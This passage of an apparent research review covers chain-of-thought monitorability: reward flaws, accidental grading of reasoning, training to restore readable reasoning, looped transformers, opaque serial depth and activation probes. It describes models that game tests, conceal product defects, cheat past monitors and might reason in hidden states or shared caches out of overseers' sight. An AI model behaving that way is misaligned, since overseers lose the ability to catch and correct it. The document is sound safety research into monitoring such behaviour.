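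Yan and Hewitt noticed that the models mostly reasoned about what was in their prompts, and used this to make the exploits visible. They had a language model compare high-scoring and low-scoring attempts and guess what the reward favoured, then added the best description to the prompts during training. The models began to write things like "We need to produce buggy solution", and monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the metric. Developers do not need to know about the flaw in advance to use the method. The description itself might be just as useful to them, since it could reveal a faulty reward before it does more damage.

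### Reinforcement learning that raises monitorability

Rewarding only results can also make a model easier to monitor. OpenAI had seen monitorability rise early in its training runs and then level off. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, published in February 2026, tested how general the effect was by training two small open models on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and mixtures of these.

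In the first 300 steps, the best g-mean² score rose by between 0.06 and 0.17, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, the further change ranged from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.09. The early figures somewhat overstate the gains because they compare the starting model with the best of several later checkpoints, and noise alone would make the best one look like an improvement. However, training Qwen3-4B on science questions made it considerably harder to monitor on tests of code and sandbagging.

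Instruction-following data helped most. The researchers took two models already trained on the other subjects and trained them for 600 more steps on instructions alone. Their peak scores were 0.64 and 0.57, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 without any instruction data. Models that performed better on tasks were not reliably more monitorable.

The improvement seems to have come from narrower, more predictable responses and from more attention to the prompt. The models did not depend more on their written reasoning to reach an answer. Most of the tests relied on a hint in the prompt, and a model that attends more closely to its prompt may mention the hint more often. Yan and Hewitt avoided such tests because a monitor can succeed by matching the hint to its mention in the reasoning. The gains may therefore be weak evidence about cheating that a model learned in training and that the prompt does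 not mention.

### Illegible reasoning

Even if a model puts everything important into its chain of thought, a monitor might not be able to read it. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reproduce a passage from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that includes the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". They define language drift as the distance between the text a model produces and the text people would produce:

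LD(π) = average over prompts *x* of *D*(*P*(reasoning and answer | *x*) ‖ π(reasoning and answer | *x*))

Here *P* is the distribution of human language, π is the model, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the model gives very low probability to text that people are likely to write. Nobody can calculate *P*, but it can still be used in proofs.

Sullivan and Koller proved that reinforcement learning on final answers sets no upper limit on how far a model's reasoning can drift. Two models that give the same answers earn the same reward, even if one reasons in English and the other in gibberish. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, sets a limit because moving too far from the examples makes the model worse at predicting them. The proofs concern how much drift each kind of training permits and don't establish how much happens in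 practice.

The researchers suspected that drift occurs when a model has to discover new ways of reasoning, and tested this on three small models using GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. Other small models read part of each reasoning trace, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to. For the Llama and Gemma models, traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even between versions with similar accuracy. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and improved mostly by learning to stop once it had answered. This fits the hypothesis, but the study tested only one model of that kind on one set of problems, so some other peculiarity of Qwen could explain the result.

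Llama and Gemma models trained with different random seeds also had more trouble following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on the same tasks as the agent, but with a different seed, might therefore not be a reliable monitor.

A further theorem states that limiting drift always limits the maximum reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must accept more and more drift to keep advancing. The theorem doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that reasoned in perfect English and always gave the right answer would have infinite drift, because people sometimes answer wrongly and the model never would. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still counts. Their account of DeepSeek-R1-Zero,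 a 2025 model that mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, is a better guide to how much performance is lost by keeping reasoning readable. Penalising the mixture improved readability but reduced performance.

### Pressure for brevity

Developers have a commercial reason to shorten reasoning, since every token takes time and money to generate. In the coin-flip task, a length penalty was one of the rewards that conflicted with the output reward. It led the model to use abbreviations that made its reasoning ambiguous.

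On harder problems, the losses have been modest. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, to reason more briefly. Another model gave each reasoning trace two ratings from 0 to 4, one for how much of the necessary reasoning it contained and one for how easily a person could follow it. After 200 training steps, the average combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on graduate-level science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics.

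In tests of OwlSight, a monitor designed to read chains of thought, researchers shortened existing traces by removing redundant text while keeping the answers and main logical steps. OwlSight's average score fell from 70 to 66 when its question described a specific behaviour and from 67 to 61 when the question was general. This is a milder test than training a model to write shorter traces, because such training doesn't guarantee that the model will keep the steps a monitor needs. Together with the earlier finding that small models trained to be brief still mostly acknowledged what had influenced them, these results suggest that moderate shortening reduces monitorability but doesn't eliminate it.

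Shortening a model's reasoning can also change its behaviour. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) found that compressing reasoning often made models less safe, more prone to hallucination or less reliable across languages. Standard accuracy benchmarks did not reveal these changes, so a developer who checked only those could conclude that the compression had done no harm.

### Reasoning that reached graders by accident

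By 2026, the major developers generally aimed to keep the chain of thought away from the software and models that assign rewards, but they did not always succeed. In an April 2026 risk update for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved office tasks, the use of graphical interfaces and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

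Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed the model's reasoning. In some cases the graders were preference models, which score how good a response seems and could have rewarded reasoning for looking good. In a test on maths problems, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt performance, so the model was probably not using a private code there. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed, the success rate on transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8%. Anthropic thought the error could plausibly have affected this kind of ability, but could not separate its effect from those of other training changes.

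*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this as at least the second independent incident. An earlier error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples during the training of Opus 4.6, mostly near the end. Redwood argued that inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of examples were affected, the chance of missing all of them would be about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had about a 1% chance of catching the smaller error, so developers also need automated tests. Redwood suggested a test that changes the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checks whether the reward changes.

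The critique praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later built a system to scan its past training runs and found it had made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete records of the model's attempts at a task). OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done substantial harm. Access to the chain of thought had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

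The reviewer mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. But the evidence could not rule out a rare but important effect. Suppose a model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or 15 in every million trajectories overall, and the grader penalised it each time. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in its monitorability score, because the tests measure other things. A monitor would probably still catch the model taking a harmful action, but the developer would have lost an early sign that something was wrong. The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3% that training had suppressed something of this kind.

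OpenAI also ran experiments that, with one exception, put pressure on the chain of thought in more samples than the real incident did. The properties it measured did not change substantially. The reviewer found this convincing for those properties, but thought that rare admissions of bad intent might respond differently. The reviewer's judgement also relied on trusting OpenAI, which did not share some of its evidence or how much computing it used. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, similarly complain that developers' reports in general rest largely on private evaluations that outsiders can't easily repeat.

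Even when graders can't see the reasoning, training on final answers puts indirect pressure on it, and models trained on earlier models' outputs may inherit those models' habits. Redwood Research thinks these effects could well matter more than the accidental grading, and warns against assuming that a ban on training the chain of thought is enough.

### Training to restore monitorability

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, published in October 2026, proposes a separate stage of training to make the chain of thought more informative. Anwar and colleagues reward a chain of thought for making the model's own output more predictable. Earlier attempts to reward a model whenever a monitor made a correct judgement about it had brought only limited and inconsistent gains. That approach also requires developers to know in advance which behaviour to look for.

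For each prompt *x*, the model produces *n* chains of thought *z*, each followed by an output *o*. The reward for the *i*th chain of thought is

*rᵢ* = (1/length of *oᵢ*) × [log π(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zᵢ*) − log((1/*n*) × Σₖ π(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zₖ*))]

The first term measures how likely the output is after its own chain of thought, and the second measures how likely it is on average across all *n* chains of thought. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of three others, the average is 0.275 and the difference in logs is about 1.07. If the output is equally likely after every chain of thought, the reward is zero. A chain of thought that could just as well have led to an honest fix or a trick therefore gets little reward.

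A model could also earn this reward by inventing a code, in which a harmless phrase always precedes a particular trick. To discourage this, the full objective limits how far the model can change what it does after any given chain of thought:

maximise *R*(*r*), subject to *D*(π ‖ π₀) ≤ ε

*R* concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, so the model can't raise its score by improving those that are already clear. *D* measures how much the outputs that follow a given chain of thought differ from those of the original model π₀, and ε is the largest difference allowed. Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models they had deliberately made hard to monitor.

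| Model | Cause of the loss | Measure | Before recovery | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Training for brevity | Rating from 0 to 4 on science questions | 3.48 | About 3.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Training against a monitor | Cheating that a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Training on documents about a monitor and the threat of shutdown | Deceptive answers that a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

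The first model regained 56% of what it had lost on the science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it regained only 24%, so the paper's summary overstates the recovery by describing it as "most or all" of the loss.

In the second case, the model had learned to pass a programming task's visible tests while failing hidden ones. Its cheating fell from 86% of attempts to 27%, and cheating that escaped the monitor fell from about 85% of all attempts to 17%. The monitor's false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. But the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, and its g-mean² score would be roughly 0.36, not far above the 0.25 for random flagging. Without the limit on changed outputs, the monitor caught 55% of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20% of honest attempts.

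The third model answered customers' questions and had learned to conceal product defects. It denied a defect in 56% of relevant cases before the new training and 25% after. In both this task and the programming task, much of the benefit came from the model behaving better, and the rest came from the remaining misbehaviour becoming easier to see. The better behaviour is welcome, but it makes it harder to judge how well the method exposes what a model would have done anyway.

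The method also helped with models that had not been degraded. On three safety benchmarks, two monitors were 3 to 11 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether a response would be unsafe, with safe and unsafe cases weighted equally. On other tests the chains of thought grew longer, in one case about doubling in length, which would make the model more expensive to run.

Anwar and colleagues have not yet shown that the gains extend to monitoring failures that arise naturally in stronger agents, or that they persist after further training. A model trained with this objective could still learn to write reasoning that looks easy to monitor while keeping the ability to hide things. The objective also rewards reasoning that predicts an output, whether or not the reasoning explains it. For example, "Return £7.40 for a 3-kilogram parcel" perfectly predicts the delivery-charge agent's edit,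 but a monitor still couldn't tell whether the agent was cheating or had misunderstood the pricing rule.

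## Looped transformers and latent reasoning: models that compute more between words

Training affects what a model writes in its chain of thought, but the architecture limits how much the model can work out without one. A looped transformer raises that limit by running the same layers several times before each token. Other designs feed activations from one reasoning step into the next without producing a token in between. Both are forms of latent reasoning, but they differ greatly in how much reasoning they could keep out of the text.

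The idea of looping dates from 2018. It drew wide attention in September 2026, after reports that GPT-6 Astra used it.

### Huginn, a looped model

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. They thought it wasteful to reduce every intermediate result to a single word, and hoped that a model could also learn kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking.

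Huginn has three parts. Two opening layers, the prelude, turn the text into activations. Four middle layers, the core, run repeatedly. Two closing layers, the coda, turn the result into probabilities for the next token. With *r* loops, the calculation is:

*e* = prelude(text)
*s*₀ = random numbers
*sᵢ* = core(*e*, *sᵢ*₋₁), for *i* = 1 to *r*
next-token probabilities = coda(*sᵣ*)

The core receives *e* again on every loop, so it works from both the original text and its own previous result. The random starting point makes the model more likely to settle into much the same state wherever it begins.

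The effective depth is the number of layers a token passes through, counting repeats:

2 + 4*r* + 2

At 32 loops this is 132 layers, and at 64 loops it is 260. The model stores only eight distinct layers in either case.

Training used a random number of loops, averaging about 32, with most draws lower and a few much higher. This is why a user can choose the number of loops later. To save memory, the researchers calculated updates to the core from only the last eight loops.

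Two earlier training runs failed. In the first, the activations for every token in a passage became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the results of its previous loops, and its predictions were no better with 32 loops than with one. The researchers solved this by changing how the network rescales its activations and by training more slowly. Looping makes longer hidden computation possible, but a model doesn't necessarily learn to use it.

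The successful run did learn to use it, to an extent that depended on the task:

| Loops | Effective layers | SciQ (science questions) | MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 47.1% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 20 | 84.8% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 36 | 91.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68 | 93.6% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 132 | 93.5% | 31.4% |

On SciQ, which mostly requires recall, Huginn came close to its best score with eight loops. Its MMLU scores were still rising at 32 loops, but remained close to the 25% expected from guessing. It improved most on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, solving none with one loop and 42% with 32, under the more lenient of two scoring rules. The model could also write out its working on GSM8K, so the loops added to a chain of thought rather than replacing it.

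Going beyond 32 loops made little difference in conversation. On MT-Bench, a test of chat responses, Huginn scored 5.66 with 32 loops and 5.69 with 64, with a standard error of about 0.39. More loops were useful when the prompt contained more information. On a set of hard science questions, performance levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt had no worked examples, and after about 32 loops when it had 25 to 50 examples.

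*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested whether loops could replace written reasoning by instructing Huginn not to write out its working on GSM8K and varying the number of loops. None of the loop counts tested brought it close to its accuracy with a written chain of thought. This is reassuring about Huginn, but it is a small model by current standards, and nobody had trained it specifically to reason without words. Geiping and colleagues acknowledged a concern that moving reasoning into activations would make oversight harder.

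### How to measure opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to compare such models, because a layer in one design may do more than a layer in another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed a more exact measure, called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of computing steps, each depending on the one before, that a model can perform between one readable point and the next.

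To calculate it, the researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, break the network into simple operations with at most two inputs. Each operation counts as one step, and operations that can happen at the same time count only once. Adding up *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, because a machine can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. The depth of a network that computes a function *f* is

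Depth(*f*) = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute *f*, of the longest path through the circuit

The definition excludes astronomically large circuits, since a big enough lookup table could replace almost any computation with a shallow one. Nobody can search all the remaining circuits for a large model, so the researchers write down one and measure its longest path, which gives an upper bound.

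Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies (1 step), adds four numbers (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), for a total of 4.
- The output multiplies (1 step) and adds four numbers (2 steps), for a total of 3.

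The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The same method gives 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, each at its maximum text length. Text length hardly matters, since doubling it adds only 20 steps in the larger model.

This number matters in theory because, under widely believed conjectures in computer science, shallow circuits cannot solve some planning problems, even if the circuits are very wide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a model of limited depth would struggle to do much planning before its next token. But the depth is only an upper limit, and a model might use very little of it, as Huginn did in its second failed run.

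The result also depends heavily on which points in the computation count as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts a block of text all at once and refines it over many steps. Each step passes activations as well as draft tokens to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculated that DiffusionGemma's depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people cannot interpret those intermediate states, and 1.1 times if they can.

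Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) offer a rule for such cases in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They count a point as readable only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code. The model's possible outputs at that point must not have expanded beyond that material, and developers must not have retrained the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Under this rule, DiffusionGemma has a high opaque serial depth.

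Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect the result, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish. This lets developers work out the depth before they train a model, but it also means the measure can't detect obfuscated reasoning or language drift. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, gets a high figure because of long chains of very small calculations, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their definition.

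### Looping compared with feeding activations forward

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the number of activations per token in each layer, *S* is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With 8,192 activations and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, so a 64-layer model has a depth of about 5,504. A 32-layer model has half that depth, 2,752, and reaches 5,504 when it is run twice.

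*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "Chain of Continuous Thought". Coconut feeds the last layer's activations straight back into the model as the next input, instead of turning them into a token first. One of these "continuous thoughts" can represent several possible next steps, so the model can explore them together instead of committing to one. Coconut did better than a written chain of thought on some logic problems that require a lot of search.

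Each continuous thought can build on everything the previous one worked out, so the depth increases with every thought. If the 64-layer model used this method for 1,000 thoughts, its depth would be about 5.5 million. Counting only layers, the three designs compare as follows:

| Design | Longest unreadable chain after 1 reasoning step | After 10 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 layers, run once per token | 64 | 64 | 64 |
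| 32 layers, looped twice per token | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 64 layers, with Coconut's continuous thoughts | 64 | 640 | 64,000 |

In the first two designs, each reasoning step ends in a token that people can read, and the count starts again, so the depth is bounded however long the model reasons. With Coconut, the only bound is the number of thoughts the developer allows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a lasting memory made of activations would remove even that limit, because a model could keep building on what it had stored in earlier sessions.

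### How much looping has gained

Ouro, a later family of looped models, uses four loops. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that versions with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters match conventional models with up to 12 billion. The paper attributes this to better use of knowledge, not to storing more of it.

This saves an impressive amount of memory, but not necessarily computation. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that a looped model should be compared with a conventional one that takes as much computation to train. Running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much computation as running 10.4 billion once, so a conventional model given the same extra computation might have roughly matched Ouro's results. Gao, Chen and colleagues would compare Huginn with a model of 112 billion parameters, which seems too harsh,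 because less than half of Huginn's parameters are in the repeated core, and Geiping and colleagues put its training computation close to that of a 32-billion-parameter model.

Gao and colleagues then tried to beat a conventional model on equal terms. Their largest model, Loopie, is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 2 billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token. It runs each layer twice before moving on to the next, whereas Huginn and Ouro run a whole stack of layers before repeating it.

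The team started from a conventional design with 48 layers and 30 billion parameters. Replacing these with 24 layers, each run twice, kept the amount of computation the same but halved the memory needed for stored activations. Each chip could then process twice as many text sequences at a time, which made better use of the hardware. The team spent the time this saved on a larger model, with 27 layers and 2,304 activations per token instead of 2,048. A training step took about as long as before, but involved more work:

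(27 × 2 × 2,304²) / (48 × 2,048²) ≈ 1.42

Some commentators have described Loopie's efficiency gain as about 30%, which fits this calculation if they mean time saved, since 1/1.42 is about 0.70. Measured as work done in the same time, the gain is 42%. Both figures are approximate because the formula omits some work, such as communication between chips. The paper attributes the whole speed-up to the larger batches, so a developer whose chips already had spare memory might gain less.

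In training runs of 800 billion tokens, Loopie trailed the conventional model at first, then overtook it after about 600 billion and stayed ahead on the average of eight benchmarks. Smaller looped models also beat their conventional counterparts in all four pairs that the team trained. Loopie's depth matters more for monitorability. It passes each token through 54 layers, only an eighth more than the 48 of the original design, so the gain in efficiency required very little extra hidden depth.

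### Why developers have used few loops

Loop counts in the larger published models have fallen, from an average of 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Loopie, mainly because training computation rises roughly in proportion to the number of loops. A developer could spend the same computation on more parameters or more data. Gao and colleagues compared looping a small model's layers several times with giving it several times as many distinct layers. They found that two loops gave the most benefit relative to the computation required. They say more loops might be worthwhile where computation is cheap once the model is in use.

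*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) found a more favourable result for higher loop counts, but only on some tasks. It compared a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters to a conventional model about twice its size, trained with the same amount of computation. With four or five loops, the looped model matched the larger one on reasoning tasks but had a lower overall average. Raising the loop count from one to five improved the looped model's average from 36.6 to 46.9 but required more computation for every answer.

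Looping adds waiting time, since each loop has to finish before the next can start. It also uses more memory. While generating text, a model stores its activations for earlier tokens in a key–value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. A looped model normally needs a separate cache for each loop. For this reason, *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes high loop counts as impractical for many devices with limited memory.

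Training can also become unstable. Nanbeige4.2-3B is an open model that runs 22 layers twice. According to Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, the team behind it found that further loops brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

Large loop counts could still become worthwhile. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) describes a way to avoid the extra computation by using fewer experts on each loop as the number of loops rises. In its small test models, this raised the effective depth from 10 layers to 60 while keeping total computation nearly constant. If a method like this worked in a large model, it would remove much of the economic pressure that has kept depth down.

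### Is looping different from adding layers?

Some researchers see no special danger in looping. By the calculation above, a 32-layer model looped twice can't perform a longer chain of hidden computation than a 64-layer model can. The looped model might be slightly easier to monitor, because reusing the same weights restricts what the second pass can compute.

But reusing weights could also help a model reason silently. Suppose a question asks for the birthplace of a film's director. The model has to recall who directed the film, then where that person was born. In an ordinary transformer, the birthplace may be stored in a layer that the model has already passed by the time it identifies the director. If the whole stack runs again, the model can look it up on the next pass. Gao and colleagues cite research suggesting that looping helps with this kind of problem, though they also note evidence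 that the benefit depends on where the extra computation goes and not on repetition alone. The advantage should be smaller in Loopie, which never returns to an earlier layer after moving on. A looped model may therefore be better or worse at silent reasoning than an ordinary model of equal depth.

The more serious worry is about what happens after release. To deepen an ordinary model, a developer has to train a new one, which is slower and more expensive the deeper it is. According to Sheffield and colleagues, depth has grown so slowly in open models that doubling it through looping would match years of ordinary growth. They don't see replacing 120 layers with 60 run twice as a big change, but they note that the same design could go much deeper.

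Changing a single setting makes a model like Huginn run more loops between words. Huginn ran with 64 loops without further training, although its training had rarely included so many. A company that had promised to limit hidden reasoning could therefore break that promise almost overnight if a competitor pulled ahead.

How easily this would work for other models is uncertain. Huginn's training deliberately varied the number of loops. A model trained only with two loops might gain nothing from ten, and Gao and colleagues warn that looped models can drift or "overthink" unless their designers keep the repeated computation stable. If a model's training included high loop counts, a low count in the released version therefore offers much less assurance about later versions.

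When a looped model has the same depth as an ordinary one, there is good reason not to treat it as much harder to monitor today. The concern about the next version remains, because the developer of a looped model can increase its depth at short notice in a way that the developer of an ordinary model can't.

### Reusing cached states across tokens

The bound on a looped model's depth also depends on how it stores its KV cache. Usually, each loop reads the cache entries that the same loop made for earlier tokens. Information can then move from earlier tokens to later ones, but it can get from a late loop back to an early one only through the generated text.

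The arrangement uses a lot of memory, which is a practical reason to share records between loops. Geiping and colleagues tried this with Huginn by giving each token a fixed number of slots and reusing them in rotation. With 16 slots, loop 17 overwrites the record that loop 1 made, so the next token's first loop reads a record made by loop 17 of the previous token.

That record carries the result of 16 more loops of computation than the first loop could normally use. The next token can add another 16 loops and pass the result on in the same way. Since the core has four layers, the longest hidden chain grows by about 64 layers per token, or 64,000 over 1,000 tokens, which is comparable to Coconut. The model would still have to produce tokens to keep the chain going, but they could be filler while the real reasoning passed through the cache. Sheffield and colleagues accept this argument, which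 first appeared in an online post, and conclude that depth in such a model would grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

Geiping and colleagues also tried a more direct shortcut, starting each token from the final state of the previous token instead of from random numbers. This too removes the bound, and it required no retraining.

These shortcuts are optional, and a path for information is not evidence that a model reasons along it. A looped model with separate records for each loop still has bounded depth. Nanbeige's developers halved the size of the cache by sharing records, but the model performed worse, and they released the version with separate records. Huginn's performance in conversation didn't change measurably when it shared records, and starting from the previous token's state saved only one or two loops per token on average. However, Huginn's training never included either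 shortcut, so it couldn't have rewarded using them for long calculations. Training a model with shared records from the start would reward that use whenever hidden reasoning improved its answers. The number of loops per token is therefore not enough to establish that a model's depth is bounded. Overseers also need to know whether early loops can read what later loops stored.

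## Whether monitors can read reasoning that is not written down

If a model's text reveals less of its reasoning, overseers might be able to read its activations instead. Current methods either train a probe to answer one fixed question about the model or translate activations into words.

### How a probe works

To build a probe that detects cheating by the delivery-charge agent, a developer could:

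1. collect a thousand coding sessions and label each one honest or cheating;
2. run the model on them and save its activations at a few layers;
3. adjust a set of weights, one per activation, until the weighted sum tends to be high for cheating and low for honest work;
4. check the result on new sessions.

With activations *a*, weights *w* and a constant *b*, the simplest kind of probe calculates

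P(cheating) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *a* + *b*)))

If a model had only two activations, 2.0 and −1.0, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and *b* = −1, the sum would be 3.0 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability about 0.82. Real models have thousands of activations per token in each layer, but the arithmetic takes little compute compared with running the model. However, a probe outputs only a number, so it can't describe a plan.

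### How activations become text

The simplest translator is the logit lens. A model's output step normally turns the last layer's activations into token probabilities. As *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains, the logit lens applies that step to activations from earlier in the computation, which produces a ranked list of tokens. This needs no training, but it works poorly where the earlier activations are not in the same format as the last layer's.

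The Jacobian lens tries to correct for the difference in format. Researchers run the model on many texts and measure how a small change in each earlier activation would change each later one. They average these measurements into a table *J* and use it to convert the activations before decoding them:

readout = output step(*J* × earlier activations)

This still produces a list of tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that produces sentences. It uses two copies of the model under study:

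1. The verbaliser receives a set of activations and writes a description of them.
2. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activations.
3. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction closer to the original.

If the description omits something important, the reconstructor is unlikely to recover it, so training favours informative text. Training does not directly reward text for being true or even readable, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code, but the descriptions became more informative over training for three Claude models. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated these findings with other methods.

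### Written and hidden reasoning compared

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how well such methods make up for a missing chain of thought. They compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. One answers directly and one writes out its reasoning. The other two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reason in six hidden states before answering, feeding activations forward much as Coconut does. SIM-CoT was also trained with a decoder that learned to reconstruct a written reasoning step from each hidden state, so the model comes with a tool for translating its hidden states into text.

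The models answered primary-school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. As in OpenAI's intervention tests, some prompts included a hint, and a monitor had to predict whether the model had relied on it. The hints, such as "I think the answer is 1020", were always correct. A model counted as relying on a hint if it gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present.

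The published CODI and SIM-CoT maths models did worse with hints, so the researchers fine-tuned all the models to exploit the hints. Accuracy with hints then exceeded 90% for every model, while accuracy without hints barely changed.

The table gives each monitor's average AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen case of reliance on the hint higher than a randomly chosen case without such reliance. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The text monitors are language models fine-tuned for the task.

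| Model | Maths: visible text | Maths: text plus logit lens | Maths: probe | Everyday questions: visible text | Everyday questions: text plus logit lens | Everyday questions: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.87 | – | 0.91 | 0.71 | – | 0.94 |
| Written reasoning | 0.92 | – | 0.91 | 0.68 | – | 0.81 |
| CODI | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

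Written reasoning helped monitors in maths because a model that relied on a hint often gave an answer that contradicted its working. In one case the working arrived at 80, but the model answered 60. The answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of other cases. Everyday questions are more open-ended, so the model could write a plausible argument for whichever option the hint favoured. On these questions, the reasoning did not mention the chosen option in 26% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 7% of cases where it did not. To confirm that such mismatches mattered, the researchers replaced the reasoning in the cases of reliance with reasoning from unrelated questions, and the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

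In maths, the logit lens made up for most of the difference between hidden and written reasoning, and it often produced numbers from the calculation. On everyday questions it did not help, and mostly produced fragments or vague words such as "typically" and "especially". SIM-CoT's purpose-built decoder helped little on either task. For example, on a problem that required subtracting 198 and 209 from 600, the decoder's account of the reasoning included "216/3=72".

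Probes were usually the best monitors, and their maths scores were almost the same for all four models. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written. Their results support this for detecting reliance on hints, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can read hidden reasoning, because the main probes used activations from the answer, not from the hidden states that preceded it. Probes trained on the hidden states alone did better in maths than monitors reading the logit lens's translation, but both generally scored lower on everyday questions.

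The task may also have been too easy. Because the hints were correct, a model relied on one only when it would otherwise have answered wrongly. A monitor could therefore do well by recognising questions too hard for the model. This would explain how a text monitor scored 0.87 on the maths model that answered directly, with no written reasoning to read. Detecting that an agent is following a multi-step plan, and working out what the plan is, would be a different problem.

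The probes also transferred unevenly to new material. Their scores changed by at most 0.05 on another set of maths problems, but on questions about social situations CODI's probe fell from 0.91 to 0.74, and SIM-CoT's fell from 0.78 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. The study covered a single model with a billion parameters and did not test looped models.

### What Huginn's loops contain

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* decoded the states between Huginn's loops on 67 one-digit arithmetic problems that the model answered correctly without written working. For 2 × 3 + 1, if the model reasoned step by step, the intermediate result, 6, should become prominent before the answer, 7. Instead, both quickly became more prominent in the early loops, with no clear sign that one preceded the other.

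The result also depended on the decoder. At the end of one loop, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse". When the researchers passed the same state through Huginn's closing layers before decoding it, they got digits. A monitor using only the logit lens might have concluded that the state contained nothing relevant.

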